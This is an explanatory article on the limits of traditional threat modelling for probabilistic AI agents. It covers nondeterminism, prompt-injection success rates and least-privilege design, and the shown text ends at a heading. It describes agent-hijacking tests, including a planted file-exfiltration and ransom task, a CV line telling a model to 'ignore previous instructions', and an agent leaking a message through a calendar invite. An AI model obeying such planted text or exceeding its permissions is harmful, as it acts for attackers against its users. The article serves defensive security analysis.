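# Why traditional cybersecurity threat models struggle with probabilistic, generative and self-modifying AI systems

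## What is a threat model, and what does it take for granted?

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, what could go wrong, and what the people responsible for it will do about it. Software teams usually write one while they are still designing a product, because a flaw costs much less to fix then than after customers are running the code. Microsoft has had documented methods for threat modeling since 1999, according to *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (2008) by Adam Shostack, who worked on them there.

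Organisations now apply these methods to systems built around an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Many security researchers, and some of the companies that sell the models, argue that the methods suit these systems poorly, because the methods were developed for software whose code specifies its behaviour and an AI model's behaviour has no such specification. Others reply that an AI system is still a computer system, and that the established methods need to be adjusted rather than replaced. Judging between these views requires a fairly exact understanding of the established methods.

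### Four questions

Most current threat modeling is based on four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good job? Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains that he arrived at this wording between 2006 and 2014 and that its details matter. For example, "working on" is better than "building" because "building" invites a team to re-examine everything that already exists, including the parts it can no longer change easily.

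The question about what to do has four standard answers: mitigate the risk (add a safeguard), eliminate it (drop the feature), transfer it (to an insurer, say) or accept it. The question about whether the team did a good job began as a mechanical check that a diagram and a list of threats existed, and later came to cover whether the work was effective and worth the time. Fifteen practitioners, Shostack among them, softened it to "a good enough job" in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*. They also define threat modeling as the analysis of representations of a system, so what analysts find depends on how well the representation matches the system.

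### Diagrams, checklists and trees

Threat modellers usually draw the system as a data-flow diagram, a format older than threat modelling. Its four kinds of element are processes (pieces of code), stores (such as files and databases), external parties (such as users or other companies' servers), and the data flows that connect them. In a 2008 article for Microsoft's *Security Briefs* column, Shostack recommends circles for processes, drums for stores, boxes for external parties, and dotted lines for trust boundaries.

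A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. As a working rule, *Threat Modeling, once again*, a 2007 post by a Microsoft engineer, places a boundary wherever one component does not trust the component on the other side, and always between components that run at different privilege levels. The post tells developers to draw where data goes, because "Your threats come via data, NOT code." It says the most common beginner's mistake is to draw the order in which code runs.

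Once the team has drawn the diagram, it needs a way to find threats. Microsoft's early teams asked what attackers might do, which works only for people who can think like attackers. STRIDE, a checklist of six threats, gave everyone else a place to start. Kohnfelder and Garg introduced it to their Microsoft colleagues on 1 April 1999 in *The threats to our products*. The memo appeared in an internal journal, and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*.

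| Threat | What happens | Example from the 1999 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as another user or system | A web page copies the log-on screen and collects passwords |
| Tampering | Someone changes data improperly | An intruder alters data on its way across a network |
| Repudiation | Someone acts and can later deny it | A user deletes sensitive files and no log records it |
| Information disclosure | Someone reads what they should not | An eavesdropper reads unencrypted traffic |
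| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unusable | Malformed network traffic crashes a server |
| Elevation of privilege | An ordinary user gains an administrator's powers | Oversized input overwrites memory and runs as privileged code |

Teams apply the list by going through the diagram and asking which of the six threats could occur at each element. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* explains, for example, that every data flow is subject to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. A team may decide that one of these does not matter to it, but it will have considered all three.

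Attack trees describe attacks from the attacker's point of view. The security technologist Bruce Schneier popularised them, and *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses a physical safe as the example. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is the root. Beneath it are the ways to reach that goal: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly. Each of these may branch again. Some branches are alternatives (OR), and others are required together (AND). For example, to overhear the combination, a thief must both listen in and get the owner to say it aloud.

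The analyst then puts a cost on each leaf and works upwards by two rules:

- cost of an OR node = the lowest cost among its children
- cost of an AND node = the sum of its children's costs

The figure at the root of the tree is the price of the cheapest attack. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cheapest such attack becomes a $60,000 one, presumably hiring thugs. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the owner can ignore every attack that costs more than that.

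These trees have an ancestor outside computer security. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces them to Weiss's 1991 "threat logic trees" and notes their obvious similarity to fault trees, which safety engineers use to work out how machinery might fail without being attacked.

Both the checklist and the trees depend on a view of what security is for. Textbooks call it the triad: confidentiality (only the right people can read the information), integrity (only the right people can change it) and availability (the right people can use it when they need it). The triad comes from a classification that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* and credited to earlier specialists such as Anderson. They described three violations: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use.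 Each goal in the triad is to prevent one of these. Three of STRIDE's threats match the violations directly. The other three, spoofing, repudiation and elevation of privilege, concern identity, proof and authority, on which the goals depend.

### Language models, agents and a purchasing department

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most systems make that choice partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. The choice also depends on the model's context, which is all the text it receives at one time: the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any documents or earlier messages.

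An agent is a language model connected to tools, data and memory so that it can act as well as answer. In a March 2026 filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can call, the "harness", and the environment, which sets the outer limits on what the agent can reach. The harness is a program that runs the agent in a loop. It assembles a context and passes it to the model, the model writes a request to use a tool, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. The model then chooses again, until the task is done. Three of the four layers are therefore fairly ordinary software, and the unusual one is the model, which decides what happens next.

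In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one of its scenarios, an organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers on its own. To avoid friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract repositories, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. The agent's workflow includes a tool that the organisation regards as low-risk. Over time, other agents in the organisation come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

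The agencies give no further detail about the architecture, but this is enough for a rough data-flow diagram. The procurement agent is a process, and so are the financial systems and the other agents, each connected to it by a data flow. The contract repository, the mailbox and the agent's memory, if it has one, are data stores. Suppliers are external entities, and so is whoever runs the tool if another company supplies it.

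A conventional analyst would draw a dotted line where suppliers' email comes in and another where the tool's results return. A third belongs between the agent and the financial systems, because a program that can release money needs more protection than one that can only request it. A fourth belongs between the procurement agent and the other agents, although the organisation in the scenario has not treated that as a boundary, and the other agents trust the procurement agent's outputs implicitly. There is no obvious place for a line inside the agent's circle, because supplier emails, contract clauses, tool results and the employer's instructions all arrive in the same context.

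### Microsoft's statement of the problem

*Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, published by Microsoft's security team in 2026, says that threat modelling developed around deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input. That software had known code paths and failed in fairly stable ways. The team names three characteristics of generative and agentic systems that break many of these assumptions.

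AI systems are nondeterministic, so analysts have to reason about a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures, rather than a single path. Models are also easier to manipulate because developers train them to be helpful and compliant, which biases them towards following instructions, and because they receive data and instructions mixed together. An agent with tools and memory can turn one failure into several, since it can call other programs and store information.

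The team also wants to protect users' safety and their trust in the system's answers, alongside databases and passwords, because people may rely on a confident wrong answer even when no intruder is involved.

Microsoft overstates the contrast in one respect. Its team writes that traditional threat modelling assumes "risks can be 100% mitigated", whereas AI threat modelling accepts some residual risk, the risk that remains after all the chosen safeguards are in place. But accepting a risk is one of Shostack's four standard answers. In 1999, Kohnfelder and Garg told Microsoft's own product teams that it was often reasonable to leave denial-of-service threats unaddressed, provided that the teams identified each one and gave a reason. Older threat modellers also accepted residual risk, but they could more often say exactly which risk they were accepting.

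### Six assumptions

The slip shows how easily a critic of traditional threat modelling can criticise a caricature of it. The older texts don't list their assumptions, so the six below are this reference's reconstruction, and some of the people who wrote those texts would probably dispute parts of it.

1. The system behaves predictably.
2. Designers can keep instructions apart from data.
3. Authority comes only from granted permissions, so harm requires someone to break them.
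4. The system stays as the analysts found it.
5. Attackers have limited effort to spend.
6. The things that need protection are data and services.

The assumption of predictability is the easiest to find and the easiest to exaggerate. Kohnfelder and Garg told teams to identify threats from the design of the product, which makes sense if the design determines what the product will do. The field assumed that a flaw repeats, so that a tester can find it, a programmer can fix it, and a second test can confirm the fix. This is weaker than assuming that code is correct, which nobody in the field did; Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that no one knew how to build a system without flaws. Even ordinary software doesn't always meet the weaker assumption, because some bugs depend on timing. The difficulty with AI, according to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, is that security properties are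 yes-or-no matters, but a generative system's outcomes do not reproduce from one trial to the next.

The 2007 advice to follow the data and ignore the order of the code relies on the separation of instructions from data. On this view, data may be hostile, but it stays data unless something has gone wrong. Practitioners knew that this happens. The 1999 memo lists untrusted data that runs as code as an example of elevation of privilege, and one reader replied to the 2007 post that code is data too. Still, when input overwrites a program's memory and runs, the cause is a defect in that particular program, and a programmer can repair it. A language model reads instructions and material from strangers as one stream of text even when it is working as intended. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone places text in material that a model reads, and the model follows that text as an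 instruction.

Saltzer and Schroeder define all three of their security violations as "unauthorised" acts, which ties harm to broken permissions. Anthropic finds the same idea in current US guidance. The standard US definition of a cybersecurity incident is based on events that occur "without lawful authority", and all seven example incidents in NIST's response guide begin with an attacker. Anthropic contrasts these with hypothetical cases. In one, an agent with no access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. It had permission to edit the calendar, nobody attacked it and nothing malfunctioned, yet the user never meant to allow the message. Princeton University scholars similarly argue in *RFC AI Agent Security*, their submission to NIST, that unreliable behaviour is a vulnerability even without an adversary.

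The founding texts define threats and violations more broadly than the later guidance based on them. Kohnfelder and Garg count any harmful occurrence as a threat, "malicious or otherwise", and discuss administrators who do damage with powers they legitimately hold. Saltzer and Schroeder define an unauthorised act as one that goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and only "possibly" against the rules the system enforces. Under that 1975 definition, the calendar message would count as a violation if it disclosed something its owner wanted kept private. The narrower assumption seems to have come in through checklists and incident definitions, which require a test that someone can apply quickly.

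The assumption that a system stays as the analysts found it has the weakest support of the six. The Threat Modeling Manifesto prefers continuous refinement to a single delivery, and Schneier expected analysts to recalculate their attack trees as attacks became easier. But analysts still assume that a system changes when somebody ships a new version or grants a new permission, and that this event tells the team to redraw the diagram. Anthropic notes that many agents record preferences and summaries in their own memory as part of normal work, and nobody issues a new version when they do.

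An attack tree is useful because attackers' effort is limited, so the owner of a safe can rule out any attack that costs more than the contents are worth. Saltzer and Schroeder used the same idea when they defined "work factor" as the effort needed to get round a safeguard compared with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, which might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal. A computer trying a million a second would exhaust them in less than half a second. Their comparison therefore implied from the start that automation could make a laborious attack practical. The weakness is that analysts tend to rule out an attack as too laborious and never reconsider it.

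The things to be protected are system resources such as files in the 1999 memo, and "your data and services" in the Manifesto. The Manifesto is also meant for anyone concerned with privacy and safety, and Kohnfelder and Garg also describe "trust abuse", in which a product from a trusted company violates its users' privacy. But they discuss trust abuse in a closing section, among problems that software cannot completely address. A user's belief in a false answer would have had no obvious place on their diagram.

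### The case for continuity

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, which wrote the procurement scenario, describe AI systems as "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, operate over networks, and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. The agencies therefore recommend that organisations manage AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. Organisations can then apply established principles such as least privilege, the rule that every program and user should have only the permissions a task requires. They also avoid having two sets of rules for systems that share the same network.

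The argument is strong for the procurement agent. The scenario mostly describes excessive access that was reviewed once and then forgotten, and a competent auditor in 1999 would have objected to that without needing to know about language models. Saltzer and Schroeder justified least privilege partly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so the principle applies even when there is no attacker and even when the program is unpredictable.

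*Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026), a Microsoft post of 31 March for chief information security officers, says that AI often works much as other software does and raises the same basic concerns about access and leaks. It advises giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. Above all, it says that a deterministic mechanism, never an AI, should decide who may have access to what. This advice is compatible with Microsoft's earlier case for change, because a model's unpredictable behaviour is a reason to put predictable software around it.

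The broadest evidence of expert opinion comes from a consultation that NIST opened on 8 January 2026 with its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in May as report AI 800-5, reports wide agreement that agents present novel threats and that the fundamental principles of cybersecurity remain relevant but will need adaptation. A separate reading of the filings, the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), finds that the most common position, shared by Amazon, Microsoft and the trade body USTelecom, was to extend existing frameworks rather than build a new regime. Respondents chose to take part, and companies that would have to comply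 with a new regime have an obvious reason to prefer the old one, so the agreement is better evidence of the industry's position than of whether the old methods work.

Some respondents were less comfortable with existing frameworks. The Computing Research Association and the Computing Community Consortium wrote in a joint reply (CRA, 2026) that these frameworks were not defined for adaptive, autonomous agents and are not mature enough to respond to them effectively. The think tank CNAS, in its *Agent Security RFI* response, accepted that many of the underlying questions are old, but said that an organisation using an agent must trust the program's judgment as well as trusting it to execute its instructions, as it would with ordinary software.

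The Five Eyes agencies concede much of this in the same guidance. They write that agentic systems are harder to secure than traditional digital ones, and that analysing one component at a time is insufficient. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an agent that approves payments and handles contracts.

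## Does random behaviour defeat a threat model?

Critics who say that AI breaks threat modelling usually begin with randomness. The opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that STRIDE assumes deterministic software, and that a security team can offer only statistical assurance about AI, with wide uncertainty even then. It contrasts AI with SQL injection, an attack in which an attacker's input runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input to the database separately, but nobody can offer a comparable fix for a language model.

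The conclusion is probably right, but randomness is a poor explanation for it. The argument merges three properties:

- A system is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output.
- It is predictable if someone can foresee the output without running the system.
- It is specified if someone has written down what the output should be, so that a tester can tell a right output from a wrong one.

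Familiar systems combine these properties in different ways.

| System | Deterministic | Predictable | Specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll calculation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hash function, which reduces a file to a short fingerprint | Yes | No | Yes |
| Generator of random encryption keys | No | No | Yes |
| Language model in ordinary use | No | Partly | Partly |
| Language model with all randomness removed | Yes | Partly | Partly |

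Nobody can predict what a hash function or key generator will produce, but security engineers have been able to work with both for decades because they know exactly what each is supposed to do.

### Where the variation comes from

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, which engineers call sampling. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

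pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the purchasing agent receives a forged invoice and chooses between two tokens, "pay", with a score of 2, and "hold", with a score of 0. It pays 73% of the time at a temperature of 2, 88% at 1 and 98% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "pay" approaches 1. At a temperature of zero, the software by convention always picks the highest-scoring token, so the agent pays the forged invoice every time. In this example, lowering the temperature makes the agent's behaviour more repeatable but less secure.

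On most commercial services, even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, September 2025) explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers, and a different order can slightly change the scores it gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and every later token then builds on a different text.

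A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even when random sampling is turned off. Horace He argues that this happens because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the arithmetic software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many engineers blame the order in which the parallel parts of a chip finish. He argues that this is mostly wrong, and shows that a chip can repeat the same large calculation on the same data 1,000 times with identical results.

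Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When He replaced the arithmetic with a version that does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

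Numerical precision, the number of digits that the computer keeps, also affects how much a model's outputs vary. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, measured when outputs diverge across hardware, software and precision settings. They propose storing the model's numbers in a compact 16-bit format but calculating with them in 32 bits. Operators can thus remove much of the randomness if they accept slower processing or higher memory use.

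### A repeatable model is still unspecified

Both birthplaces in He's experiment are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Nobody had specified which one the model should give, and most uses don't require it. If the top-scoring answer had been a wrong one, such as Chicago, the repaired software would have given it in all 1,000 runs.

Repeatability is still useful to a security team. Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context so that investigators can work out what led to a failure. If the software also gave the same output for the same input, they could replay the model's part in the incident exactly, and testers could confirm that a particular prompt no longer causes the failure. But each test would cover only one prompt, and an attacker can change a word. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different 100-token prompts.

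Ordinary programs also accept far more inputs than anyone can test, since 100 bytes can take about 10²⁴¹ values. Testers cope because the code's branches treat large groups of inputs alike, and anyone with the code can see where the branches are. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can yet tell from them which prompts the model will treat alike. Untested prompts can therefore cause failures even without an attacker. Microsoft notes that models perform unevenly across languages and dialects, so a company that has tested its purchasing agent in English knows rather little about how the agent will handle an invoice in Tagalog.

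Some of an AI system's behaviour is easier to specify than the rest, though. Nobody can write down the one correct summary of a supplier's email, but a few lines of ordinary code outside the model can enforce a rule such as "no payment above $5,000 to a supplier added in the past month", whatever the model does. Microsoft advises teams to set "never do" boundaries like this early. With such rules in place, the assumption of predictable behaviour fails for the model's words but can still hold for many of the actions they would trigger.

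### How cryptographers use probability

Chance alone does not defeat a threat model, as cryptography shows. A common type of encryption key is a string of 128 random bits, and the probability that an attacker guesses it on the first try is 1 in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. An attacker who made a trillion guesses a second for a billion years would have roughly one chance in 11 billion of finding the key.

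Cryptographers even accept a chance of error in their own tools. Some kinds of key require large prime numbers, and programs usually check candidates with the Miller–Rabin test. Each round of the test uses a randomly chosen number to look for evidence that the candidate is not prime. Any given non-prime passes a round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing 40 rounds is at most (1/4)⁴⁰, about 8 × 10⁻²⁵.

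Cryptographers ignore a failure if its probability is negligible, which means that as the key length n grows, the probability eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every fixed power c. Designers choose n, and each extra bit halves the chance that a guess is right. The randomness comes from the defender's generator, which the attacker can't influence, so that chance stays the same however cleverly the attacker guesses.

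An attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that succeed under stated test conditions, has no such backing. Testers measure it only on the attacks they try, and real attackers can try others. No setting on a language model halves the rate on demand. Even a measured rate of one in a million would be 10³³ times higher than 10⁻³⁹.

Cryptographic guarantees hold only if no shortcut beats guessing, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in common use, and if the random number generator's output is random. A programming error in Debian Linux, discovered in 2008, had limited users' keys to a pool so small that an attacker could try them all. But cryptographers can list these conditions, and when one fails, they know which figures no longer hold.

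### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attack attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts is therefore weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying freely.

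A 1% success rate can also arise when one prompt in 100 always works and the other 99 never do. An attacker who picks one prompt and sends it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, while one who sends each prompt once is certain to succeed. A tester who tried every prompt once would expect to measure 1% whether success was random or depended only on the prompt, and would have to repeat some prompts to tell the difference.

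The defences differ too. If one prompt always works, testers can find it and developers can try to block it, much as they would fix an ordinary bug. If every prompt works 1% of the time, there is no single prompt to find and block, so the operator has to limit the number of attempts or the damage a successful one can do.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by its US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), showed this early on. Agent hijacking is a form of prompt injection in which planted text makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. The study used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office, travel, Slack and banking software. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that Anthropic has since replaced many times, so the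 absolute hijacking rates are out of date.

To test the effect of repetition, the researchers chose five malicious tasks. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to email the user's five largest files to an outsider, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt at each task and 80% after 25.

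By the formula, 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance of success each would all fail less than once in a billion times. The measured success rate is much lower than this implies because some tasks were harder and succeeded far less often than others. If one task always succeeds and another never does, their average success rate is 50% after one attempt and still 50% after a thousand. Putting an average rate into the formula overstates the effect of repetition whenever the tasks differ in difficulty.

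Improving the attacks made more difference than repeating them. The researchers worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks against this particular model, using some of the simulated office tasks, and then tested them on office tasks they had held back. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. They also worked in the travel, Slack and banking simulations, which they were not designed for. Extra thought from an attacker does not make a sound cipher seven times easier to break, so the agent's vulnerability to better-designed attacks seems a more serious problem for a threat model than its randomness.

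### What the newer figures show

AI companies now publish some attack success rates by number of attempts in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan that used "very strong" attacks. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, including results from tests of an agent that operates a graphical interface.

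Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios. Its 1,130 attacks came from a competition whose organisers kept the ones that worked well across several models. The table below compares the measured rates with those the independence formula predicts from a single attempt.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
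|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

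The measured rate is below the formula's prediction in every row, and for Opus 4.5 the gap widens with more attempts. This is expected if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. An analyst who had only the single-attempt rate of 4.7% for Opus 4.5 would have greatly underestimated the risk from a persistent attacker by using that rate directly, and greatly overestimated it by compounding the rate to 99%.

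The rows come from different tests, so the fall from 63% to 2.0% does not measure progress. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can be compared fairly because they faced the same benchmark, and the rate of successful attacks within 15 attempts fell by nearly two-thirds between them. A single attempt succeeded more often against GPT 5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series, than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. Anthropic ran the tests and had a commercial interest in the results, although the set-up did not obviously favour Claude. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may include some.

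A single attack success rate for an AI system is also too coarse for a threat model. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat. Through the graphical interface, the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. A team that deploys the model needs the success rate for its own tools and interface.

Some of the newest attack success rates are close to zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5's browser agents in 129 test scenarios. This suggests a low failure rate but doesn't show that it is zero. Anthropic's September card calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model so far on the newer Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic has since replaced that model too, releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

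Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist the attacks in the set but fail against new ones. The newer Gray Swan benchmark is also a fixed set, which is one reason the company also tests against attackers who adapt. In an earlier Gray Swan competition that NIST helped to analyse, more than 400 participants, who could adapt their attacks, made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model.

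### Likelihood times impact

Risk managers have traditionally ranked risks by multiplying how likely each one is by how much harm it would do. Microsoft says this "doesn't work for massively scaled systems". In its example, a behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a product used worldwide. Microsoft argues that multiplying a severe impact by such a small likelihood gives false comfort and encourages teams to dismiss the risk.

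The example has a mistake in its units. One in a million is a rate per interaction, and the analyst has to convert it to a rate per year before multiplying to find yearly losses. If people use the product a billion times a year, a one-in-a-million failure happens about 1,000 times. If each failure costs $2,000, the expected loss is $2 million a year.

Microsoft's replacement rule sets priority by impact and uses likelihood to choose the response, so people can review rare failures but frequent ones need automated controls. This rule also goes wrong unless the failure rate is converted into a number of failures. A one-in-a-million failure needs automation if it happens several thousand times a day, even though the rate alone suggests human review.

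There are better reasons to distrust an expected-loss figure. One is that nobody knows these small rates precisely. If the true rate is between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million, a billion uses will produce 100 to 10,000 failures, and a single figure omits that range. Another is that some harms are unacceptable at any rate a company could honestly promise. Microsoft is right that a team should identify those harms first, but that is a value judgement and would apply equally to a product with ten users.

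The product also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Anthropic notes that one malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that processes it. Suppose 10,000 agents read such a page. If each has an independent 1% chance of obeying the text, about 100 will, and the total will almost certainly be between 70 and 130. If instead there is a 1% chance that the text works on all of them and a 99% chance that it works on none, the expected number is still 100, but all 10,000 could be compromised at once. A company that could absorb 100 compromised agents might not survive 10,000. Making identical agents fully deterministic would move them towards the second case, because agents with the same context would then all obey the text or all ignore it.

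## Why can't an AI system keep instructions apart from data?

One malicious web page can compromise thousands of agents because an agent can treat text it reads for information as an instruction. Programmers largely fixed a similar weakness in older software, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns them not to expect the same fix to work again. The NCSC published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025.

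### How programmers ended SQL injection

SQL is the language that most programs use to query databases. Suppose a company's website lets suppliers look up their invoices by typing their name. The program pastes the name into a command:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'Acme'
```

An attacker types `x' OR '1'='1` as the name, and the program produces this:

```
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = 'x' OR '1'='1'
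```

The database's parser, which works out the structure of a command, treats the attacker's first quotation mark as the end of the name and the rest of the input as another condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every supplier's invoices.

With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a placeholder where the name would go. The database parses the command and fixes its structure before the program supplies the name. The database never parses the name as SQL, so the same attack makes it search for a company called `x' OR '1'='1`, which doesn't exist. The programmer doesn't have to recognise attacks or predict new ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) sums up the history of such flaws as "detection lost and structure won".

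According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL and few were protected against it. Better defaults made the attack rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies will repeat the pattern by building generative AI into most of their applications before they understand prompt injection.

### Why a language model has no placeholder

In David C's example, a recruitment system tells a language model to score whether a CV meets the employer's requirements, and adds the CV to the same prompt. A candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model does so, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

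The developer can put the CV inside a marked block, and AI companies train models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything in such a block. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed. But the model treats the marks as further evidence about what to write next, and nothing in its arithmetic prevents the words inside the block from changing the answer. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not as a hard security boundary. English has no parser to enforce the difference between a command and a value, as SQL does.

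Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. A model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "approve" gets the same embedding whether the employer or the candidate wrote it. Later layers combine each token's numbers with those of the surrounding text, which may provide clues about who wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart from these numbers is

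error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of numbers that trusted text produces and the distribution that untrusted text produces. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the best possible guesser is wrong 1% of the time, and its error falls to zero only if the distributions don't overlap.

Instructions and CVs share words, so their initial embeddings certainly overlap. Pant and colleagues assume that the later layers overlap too. Their result is therefore compatible with a well-trained model being very hard to fool, and with the low attack success rates of the newest models. It supports only the narrower conclusion that training and filtering inside the model cannot provide a guarantee. Their theorem also covers only the usual architecture, not future models that might process trusted and untrusted text in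 separate encoders.

Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not settle what an agent should do with text from outsiders. A supplier's name should never change what a database query does, but a CV should change the score an agent gives the candidate. Some outsiders' instructions are also helpful. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that asks the visitor to log in first. An agent that ignored every instruction in untrusted text could not buy anything from that shop. Unlike a database, an agent therefore has to decide which outsiders' instructions to follow.

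### What this does to the diagram

Programmers normally validate data that crosses a trust boundary, for example by checking that a date field contains a date and rejecting anything else. The suppliers' emails in the procurement scenario have no fixed format to check. A filter can block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but David C advises caution about this because attackers have endless ways to rephrase an attack. The supplier's text therefore crosses the boundary intact, and whatever the agent writes next, including a request to pay someone, may reflect what the supplier wants.

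An analyst should therefore trust an agent's output no more than the least trusted text in its context. This idea predates language models. In Biba's 1977 integrity model, as Narisetty and colleagues apply it to agents, a program drops to the trust level of the least trusted data it has read and then can't change anything more trusted. David C recommends a simple version, in which a model's privileges drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. This version came out of an online discussion between the software developers Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and Baibhav Bista.

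Under this rule, a procurement agent that has just read a supplier's email may do only what the supplier could do, such as submit an invoice or ask about one. It may not release money. The most important boundary on the diagram is therefore on the arrows that leave the agent. An analyst who focuses on incoming emails will put the strongest checks where they are least effective.

### The confused deputy

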